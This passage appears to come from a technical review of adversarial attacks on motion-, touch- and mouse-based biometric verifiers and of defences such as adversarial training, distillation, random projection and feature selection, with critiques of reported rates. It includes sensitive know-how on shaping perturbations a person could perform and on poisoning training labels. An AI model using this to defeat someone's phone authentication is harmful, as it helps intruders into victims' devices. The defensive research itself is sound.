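| Mimicry | Watches the victim and copies the press with his own finger | 0.51% |
| Replication | Uses an artificial copy of the victim's finger | 0.90% |
| Puppet | Presses the screen with the victim's own finger | 0.51% |

The abstract gives all three rates as below 0.90%, although the rate for the replication attack is exactly 0.90%. With 800 attempts per attack, that is about four acceptances for mimicry and the puppet attack and seven for replication. The combined system did much better against the same kinds of attack than a commercial fingerprint reader, which accepted 15.73% of the artificial fingers and every puppet attempt. But eight victims are too few to rule out that some owners are much easier to attack than others.

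Neither Ling and colleagues nor the experiments on A-Live and WhiteLie tested computed perturbations. A test on BioMoTouch could start with an intruder's real press, leave the touch pattern unchanged and perturb only the motion readings. This would show whether the touch pattern can stop an attacker who controls the motion signal completely. The mimicry results don't show this because those attackers had limited control over both signals.

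### What a body does to a small perturbation

The linear tap verifier can also be used to estimate what happens when a person tries to perform a computed perturbation. The white-box attack raises or lowers each of the window's 900 readings separately, so the signal may have to go up at one reading and down at the next, a hundredth of a second later, and nobody can move a phone that precisely.

Suppose instead that the person can hold a chosen shift for a quarter of a second at a time. All 25 readings on an axis during that time then move together, which leaves 36 shifts to choose instead of 900. If the verifier's weights have random signs, most of their effects cancel within each group. On average, moving 25 readings together has the effect of only about four weights, so the change needed per reading rises from 0.067 to

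$$0.067 \times \frac{25}{4.03} \approx 0.41.$$

The perturbation has to be about six times as large. If the weights changed slowly over time, so that neighbouring readings had weights of the same sign, less of the effect of the person's motion would cancel out.

If the person is 50 milliseconds late, every change arrives five readings late. If the original perturbation's signs are random, it then has no effect on average, because each reading moves in a direction chosen for a different reading. The slower version keeps about 80% of its effect, since 20 of the 25 readings in each group still move the right way. A perturbation meant for a person should therefore be slow and large, even though a fast one can be much smaller when software delivers it.

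Random errors in the size of the movement do less damage. If they are modelled as noise, they spread out the scores but don't change the average. Some attempts that would have passed will fail, and others will pass by luck.

Real movement adds further constraints. The six axes aren't independent, because turning a phone also changes how gravity acts on its accelerometer. The intruder's taps also vary, so a change computed for one may not suit the next. An experimenter could account for these limits by allowing only smooth, physically possible changes, shifting them slightly in time, and testing them on taps that weren't used to compute them. People could then try to perform the successful changes while holding a phone.

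## Defences that change the training data or the features

A designer can try to make the classifier harder to fool by training it on perturbed examples or by leaving out the features that are easiest to exploit. Confidence thresholds, query limits and signed sensor readings, by contrast, leave the classifier unchanged. Training on perturbed examples, known as adversarial training, is the best-known of the methods that change the classifier. As of October 2026, no published test of it on a motion-based verifier appears to give both the false acceptance rate (FAR) under attack and the false rejection rate (FRR).

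The closest experiments used voice, drawing and mouse data, and their results are weaker than they look. On mouse data, a 2024 defence outperformed adversarial training but still accepted 62% of attacks from an attacker who knew which movements the defence relied on. On voice data, another 2024 defence cut the success rate of one attack from 99% to 1%. However, that experiment reused old perturbations instead of computing new ones against the defended classifier, and it may not have measured how well the classifier recognises genuine users.

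### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the recorded windows. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each window:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the designer's. Software can't solve either exactly for a neural network, so it alternates between them:

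1. Take a batch of recorded windows with their correct labels.
2. Move each window to a random point within the cap $\varepsilon$. Then take several small gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the window back inside the cap whenever it leaves. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed windows, keeping the original labels.
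4. Return to the first step and compute new perturbations for the adjusted network.

Adversarial training perturbs impostors' windows of motion data to make the verifier more likely to accept them, and the owner's to make it more likely to reject them, while training the network to label both correctly. Sitová and colleagues built their templates from the owner's data alone, which leaves no impostor windows to perturb.

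Designers sometimes leave out the fourth step. *TSFool* (2022), which proposes an attack on time-series classifiers, describes the usual practice as generating perturbed examples from the training set and retraining with them added. If designers do this only once, the network may learn to resist those perturbations while new ones, computed for its updated parameters, still work. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that even the full loop, which makes the network robust to the attack used in training, may leave it vulnerable to others.

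The linear tap verifier shows what a classifier gives up. In the earlier example, the owner's average score was 1.2 and the impostor's −1.2. Each of the 900 readings then lies, on average, 0.067 standard deviations to one side of the midpoint for the owner and 0.067 to the other side for the impostor. Suppose that nine of the readings separate the two people much better, with an offset of 0.5, and that all readings vary independently. Ordinary training would ideally weight each reading in proportion to its offset $m_i$. If an attacker can change every reading by $\varepsilon$, the best weights are instead

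$$w_i \propto \max(m_i - \varepsilon,\; 0).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 891 weaker readings get no weight at all, because the attacker can more than cancel what each of them contributes. With the threshold at the midpoint, the FAR and FRR are equal:

| Training | Readings used | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Adversarial | 9 | 6.7% | 11.5% |

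The attack now succeeds about a fifth as often, but the phone rejects its owner ten times as often when nobody is attacking. Larger models can face the same trade-off. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which adversarial training made time-series classifiers moderately more robust but less accurate on clean data.

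Adversarial training also takes far more computation than ordinary training. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which recognises people and activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals, the inner attack used 100 steps and three restarts, or up to 300 gradient calculations per window for each one in ordinary training. A company might accept this for one shared network, but it would be a heavy burden for a system that trains a separate verifier for every owner.

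The designer must also choose how to measure the size of a change. If someone taps a hundredth of a second later than usual, many readings change even though the movement is the same. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) therefore solves the minimum-maximum problem with a distance measure that compares two signals under different time alignments. This could suit motion data, because the timing of taps and steps varies naturally.

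### The nearest tests on sensor data

Several recent defences for wearable sensors address activity recognition, such as telling walking from cycling, rather than verification. Two activities usually produce much more different signals than two people doing the same activity, so a perturbation too small to make walking look like cycling might still make one person's walk look like another's.

*WearGuard* (2025) uses a network to reconstruct a clean signal from a perturbed one, and trains the classifier to keep its internal representations consistent over time. On activity data from motion sensors, it recovered over 85% of the clean-data accuracy under each of four attacks. A test on a verifier would need to report the FAR and FRR separately and compute gradients through the reconstruction step.

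The 2023 study on detecting compromised sensors used a classifier that recognised activities from devices on the chest, wrist and ankle, and could work without some of its features. The defence compares the classifier's output using all three devices with its output when one is left out. If confidence in an activity drops sharply without the wrist device, that device may be sending false data. The defence missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. At one decision every 10 seconds, a 6% rate would mean a false alarm about every three minutes.

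The attacker in that experiment could alter only one device and didn't adapt the attack to the comparison. On a phone, software that can replace the accelerometer readings can usually replace the gyroscope readings too, which leaves no trustworthy sensor to compare with. The attacker may not need to alter both, since Kurniawan and colleagues perturbed one sensor at a time on the same activity data and obtained the activity label they wanted in 96.46% of cases.

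*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), which included gait verification, used a generator to add trigger patterns to sensor signals, then tested defences that other researchers had validated mainly on images. The defences were less effective on sensor data, which is a reason not to assume that results on images carry over. Because the study tested triggers, it doesn't show how well adversarial training would work against small computed perturbations.

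*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a test that researchers could adapt to motion-based verification. It runs PGD for 20 steps from three random starting points and counts an input as correctly classified only if the classifier is right on all three attempts. For a verifier, the experimenter would fix the threshold beforehand, then count the impostor windows accepted in at least one attempt and the owner's windows rejected in at least one. Comparing the clean FRR before and after adversarial training would show how much more often the defence makes the verifier reject the owner when there is no attack.

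The training and test data should come from different people and recording sessions, ideally with the phone in different positions. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) distinguishes transfer between models, people, body positions and datasets. A verifier trained on perturbations for a phone in a trouser pocket might not resist those that work on a phone held in the hand.

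### DeepClap's claimed resilience

In *DeepClap*, Buriro and Mwaita (2023) claim that a motion-based system resisted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) without any defence. Twenty people wore a smartwatch and made faint clapping movements while sitting, standing and walking. A neural network identified them from 82 features of the accelerometer and gyroscope signals. With two-second windows, it had an FRR of 5.73%, a FAR of 0.296% and an accuracy of about 97%.

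Under FGSM, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.01, accuracy ranged from 94.16% down to 86.5%. Buriro and Mwaita conclude that the network is resilient because accuracy "did not decrease much". But they probably compared two different kinds of accuracy. The clean figure, 96.99%, is exactly the average of the share of genuine attempts accepted and the share of impostor attempts refused:

$$\frac{94.27\% + 99.70\%}{2} \approx 96.99\%.$$

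The same calculation reproduces the reported accuracies for three- and four-second windows. If every user supplied the same number of windows, the network therefore identified 94.27% of clean windows correctly. If the attacked accuracy is also a share of windows, misidentifications rose from 5.7% to 13.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.009$. If it was instead averaged in the same way as the reported clean accuracy, the network misidentified nearly 26% of windows at that $\varepsilon$.

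The clean FAR also comes from identification. Dividing the 5.73% of misidentified windows among the 19 other users gives 0.30% each, close to the reported 0.296%. As with the attacks on tap networks, no FAR under attack is reported for a chosen account.

The changes were also very small. In a linear verifier with 82 independent features, a standard deviation of 1 for each feature and weights of equal size, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ moves the score by

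$$0.01 \times \sqrt{82} \approx 0.09$$

standard deviations. Moving it by two would take $\varepsilon = 0.22$. Buriro and Mwaita don't say how they scaled the features. If they left them in physical units, the largest change to an average acceleration was 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. Even a fragile classifier could look resilient at that size.

The experiment included no defence, so the attack had nothing to adapt to and genuine users faced no added burden. FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger test would use PGD with larger perturbation limits, alter the raw readings and target one account. Until someone runs that test, the result shows only that one small attack didn't make this network fail completely.

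### Random projection on voice and drawing data

Islam and Anam, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections* (2024), tried to protect classifiers by training them on noisy versions of users' records. They used voice data from 86 people, with 240 features per record, and drawing data from 193 people, with 65. The table shows how often perturbed records fooled the ordinary classifier and the one trained on noisy data:

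| Data | Attack | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | FGSM | 99.08% | 1.28% |
| Voice | Saliency map | 99.12% | 1.77% |
| Drawing | FGSM | 83.37% | 1.07% |
| Drawing | Saliency map | 83.46% | 9.27% |

The noise comes from projecting a record to fewer dimensions and back. The user's device creates a secret random matrix $R$ with $k$ rows and one column per feature, filled with the values +1, 0 and −1. It multiplies the record $x$ by this matrix, then applies the pseudo-inverse $R^{+}$, the closest available substitute for an inverse:

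$$\hat{x} = R^{+} R\, x.$$

The device repeats this with several matrices, adds the restored records to the originals and sends the result to a server for training.

Islam and Anam describe the restored records as close to the originals. A random projection of this kind keeps, on average, a share $k/d$ of a record's squared length, where $d$ is the number of features. That share is 77% to 92% for drawing data, with $k$ between 50 and 60, but only 31% to 42% for voice data, with $k$ between 75 and 100. A restored voice record has therefore lost, on average, more than half of the original's squared length.

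They chose $k$ with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a number of dimensions that roughly preserves the distances between $n$ points. For a tolerance $\eta$ and a parameter $\beta$ that sets the probability of success, the usual formula is

$$k \ge \frac{4 + 2\beta}{\eta^2/2 - \eta^3/3}\, \ln n.$$

Their minimums of 73 for voice and 46 for drawing match this formula only without the factor $\ln n$. With that factor, their settings require about 381 dimensions for voice and 262 for drawing, more than the data has. The lemma therefore doesn't guarantee that the projections preserved the distances between records, though the classifier could still have worked.

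The clean results may be inflated, because the classifier could have scored well by recognising near-copies of training records. Validation accuracy rose from 93.85% to 99.69% on voice and from 81.21% to 99.88% on drawing, although the noise added no new recordings. Islam and Anam put 80% of the noisy data in the training set and 20% in the validation set, and don't mention keeping versions of the same record together. If each record had one restored copy and the split was random, about 80% of the validation records would have their other version in the training set.

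The matrices may also identify the users. Each user has different matrices, and all records restored with one matrix lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace of the feature space. With $k = 50$, for example, a restored drawing record has no component in 15 of the 65 directions, and which 15 depends on the matrix. The network could therefore learn to recognise the matrix instead of the person's way of drawing.

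The attack figures raise another doubt because success against the ordinary classifiers fell as $\varepsilon$ grew, whereas larger perturbations normally cause more errors. Success was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for voice and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ for drawing. In a linear verifier with 65 independent features of unit variance, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ would move the score by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation, yet 83% of the drawing attacks succeeded. This success rate is close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy on drawing data, which was 75% in training and 81% in validation.

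These oddities would make sense if "success" counted the records that the classifier still assigned to their original user. The 1.28% on voice data would then mean that the defended classifier hardly recognised users' slightly altered records, since guessing among 86 people is right 1.2% of the time. The high validation accuracy is evidence against this explanation if the validation set contained plain records. Islam and Anam don't report accuracy on plain records separately, so it is unclear from their figures whether the explanation is right. Measuring the defended classifier's FRR on unperturbed plain records would resolve this.

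Islam and Anam also didn't try an adaptive attack. They computed the perturbations on the ordinary classifier and reused them on the defended one, which tests only whether the perturbations transfer. They argue that an attacker can't train a similar defended classifier because the matrices are secret. But they also assume that this attacker intercepts users' profiles on the way to the server, and the restored records travel the same way. Someone who obtains enough records restored with one matrix can calculate the part of the feature space they lie in, which determines the product $R^{+}R$, so he wouldn't need $R$ itself. An attacker without those records could still train substitutes with his own random matrices, since the distribution the secret matrices are drawn from is public. They leave attackers with realistic knowledge, and comparisons with other defences, to future work.

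A test on accelerometer and gyroscope data would have to keep each recording session entirely in training or entirely in testing, and compute new perturbations against the defended verifier. If the phone also applied the owner's matrix during verification, the test should pass strangers' motion through that matrix too. The phone would apply it to the motion of a thief holding the phone, and a classifier that had learned to recognise the matrix would accept the thief.

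### Choosing mouse movements that are hard to imitate

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, compared several defences on the same verifiers. In their mouse data, 21 people each performed a fixed sequence of ten cursor movements at least 66 times. The researchers trained one verifier for each of 18 people and used the other three as attackers. The attack replaces one of an attacker's ten movements with one from a generator trained to fool the verifier. The new movement can differ from the old one by any amount, so the attack isn't a small perturbation in the usual sense.

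Their defence puts a feature selector in front of the verifier. For each login, this network picks between two and five of the ten movements, and random values from the training data replace the rest. Its training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\, l_1 - \alpha\, l_2 + \beta\, l_3.$$

$l_1$ is the verifier's loss when it relies on the selected movements, $l_2$ is its loss when it relies on the others, and $l_3$ is its loss on generated attacks. The first two terms favour movements that identify the user. The third favours movements that are hard for an attacker to exploit, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

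Qin and colleagues report the share of attacks that each system rejected. The next table turns this into the share accepted, which is the FAR under attack. In one scenario the attacker knows only the verifier, and in the other he also knows which movements the selector will keep:

| Defence | Attacks accepted, verifier known | Attacks accepted, selector also known | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
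| None | 95.2% | – | 91.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 88.2% | – | 89.6% |
| Adversarial training | 80.5% | – | 87.6% |
| Selector, 5 movements | 53.7% | 71.6% | 85.1% |
| Selector, 4 movements | 34.2% | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| Selector, 3 movements | 32.6% | 68.4% | 75.1% |
| Selector, 2 movements | 27.6% | 61.6% | 70.2% |

Against an attacker who doesn't know the selector, much of the protection probably comes from discarding the forged movement. A selector that keeps two movements ignores the other eight, so the attacker may forge only a movement that the verifier never uses. This protection disappears when the attacker knows which movements count. In that case, only the two-movement selector beats adversarial training at the 10% significance level that Qin and colleagues chose ($p = 0.064$), and its error rate on ordinary mouse data is 29.8%, compared with 8.7% for the undefended verifier.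 They don't divide these errors into FAR and FRR, so it is unclear how often the selector rejects genuine users.

Selecting fewer movements accounts for a large part of the gain. A basic selector that chose two movements and was trained without the generated attacks accepted 35.6% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about the selector and 68.3% when the attacker did. Adding the attacks to its training lowered both figures by about seven or eight percentage points.

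The comparison is also unfair to adversarial training, because Qin and colleagues generated attack samples, added them to the training data and retrained the verifier, instead of recomputing the attacks throughout training. The average is unrepresentative, since three of the 18 retrained verifiers rejected between 85% and 100% of attacks, while the other 15 rejected about 4%, no more than without a defence. Qin and colleagues suspect that adversarial training suits this problem poorly, because a generated movement can closely resemble the owner's, so a verifier that learns to reject it may also reject its owner. They did not measure the FRR, which would have tested this.

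Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of on plain labels. A temperature $T$ softens these probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $z_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$. If the two raw scores of a verifier differ by 6, the leading class gets 99.75% at $T = 1$ but only 65% at $T = 10$, the value in the mouse experiment. To reach 99.75% at $T = 10$, the scores would have to differ by 60. When the software sets the temperature back to 1 for everyday use, a gap that large rounds to complete certainty and the gradient of the loss vanishes.

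Distillation makes FGSM fail without necessarily moving the decision boundary, and an attacker can still get a useful gradient from the raw scores. Qin and colleagues describe distillation as effective against white-box attacks but weak against transferred ones. However, Kurniawan and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the model's gradients, succeeded every time against distilled networks. The 88.2% on mouse data is consistent with Kurniawan and colleagues' account.

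Even the attacker who knows the selector isn't fully adaptive. The researchers trained the generators against the verifier alone, then chose among those whose movement the selector would keep. A stronger attack would train the generator against the selector and verifier together. It could also forge every selected movement. With two movements selected, the attacker would then control all the behaviour the verifier uses.

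Nobody had to perform the generated movements. Qin and colleagues simulated human imprecision by adding random noise to each of a movement's 160 velocity values. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average distance from the intended path is about $6.78\sigma$. An experiment in which people followed a moving target with a cursor gave an average distance of one-eighth of the average speed $\bar v$, so they set

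$$\sigma = \frac{\bar v}{8 \times 6.78} \approx 0.0184\, \bar v.$$

This formula leaves out the time between velocity values, which is needed to convert between speed and distance. If the eighth is an eighth of a second and the software records the mouse 100 times per second, $\sigma$ should be a hundred times larger, or 1.84 times the average speed. Noise that strong at every value wouldn't resemble a hand movement either, because people's errors last much longer than a hundredth of a second. The simulated attackers may therefore have been far more precise than real ones, and the selector may have learned to avoid the wrong movements.

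A motion version of the selector would have to choose among taps, gait cycles or sensor channels, because phone motion doesn't come in ten fixed movements. Lyu and colleagues tried a related idea on gait. To resist imitators who had trained to walk like the victim, they used changes in the direction of acceleration as the main feature, and their system performed about as well as one with several sensors. For computed perturbations, an experimenter would need to show that the chosen features still separate people, that an attacker who knows the features needs larger changes, and that real people can't produce those changes by moving the phone.

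### When an attacker can reach the training data

Defences that change the training data assume that the original labels are right. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels. They used touchscreen and motion-sensor data from 51 people, added a fixed pattern to copies of impostors' sequences and labelled the copies as the owner's. For a recurrent network trained on typing data, the FAR on ordinary impostors rose from 16% to 24%, and the share of genuine attempts accepted fell from 84% to 76%.

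The pattern itself helped the attacker less than the attack success rates suggest. In the tapping task, the same type of network accepted 41% of sequences with the pattern, but also 40% of ordinary impostors. In the photo gallery task, it accepted 25% with the pattern and 32% without. On these two tasks, the poisoning made the verifier worse in general but gave the attacker little advantage over other impostors.

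Adversarial training wouldn't correct the false labels and could make them more harmful. For each poisoned window, it would find nearby windows that the network rejects and train the network to accept them as the owner's. One false example could then cause the network to accept windows in a region of size $\varepsilon$ around it. In Islam and Anam's design, such examples would also be hard to detect on the server, because the user's device alters the records with a secret matrix before sending them.
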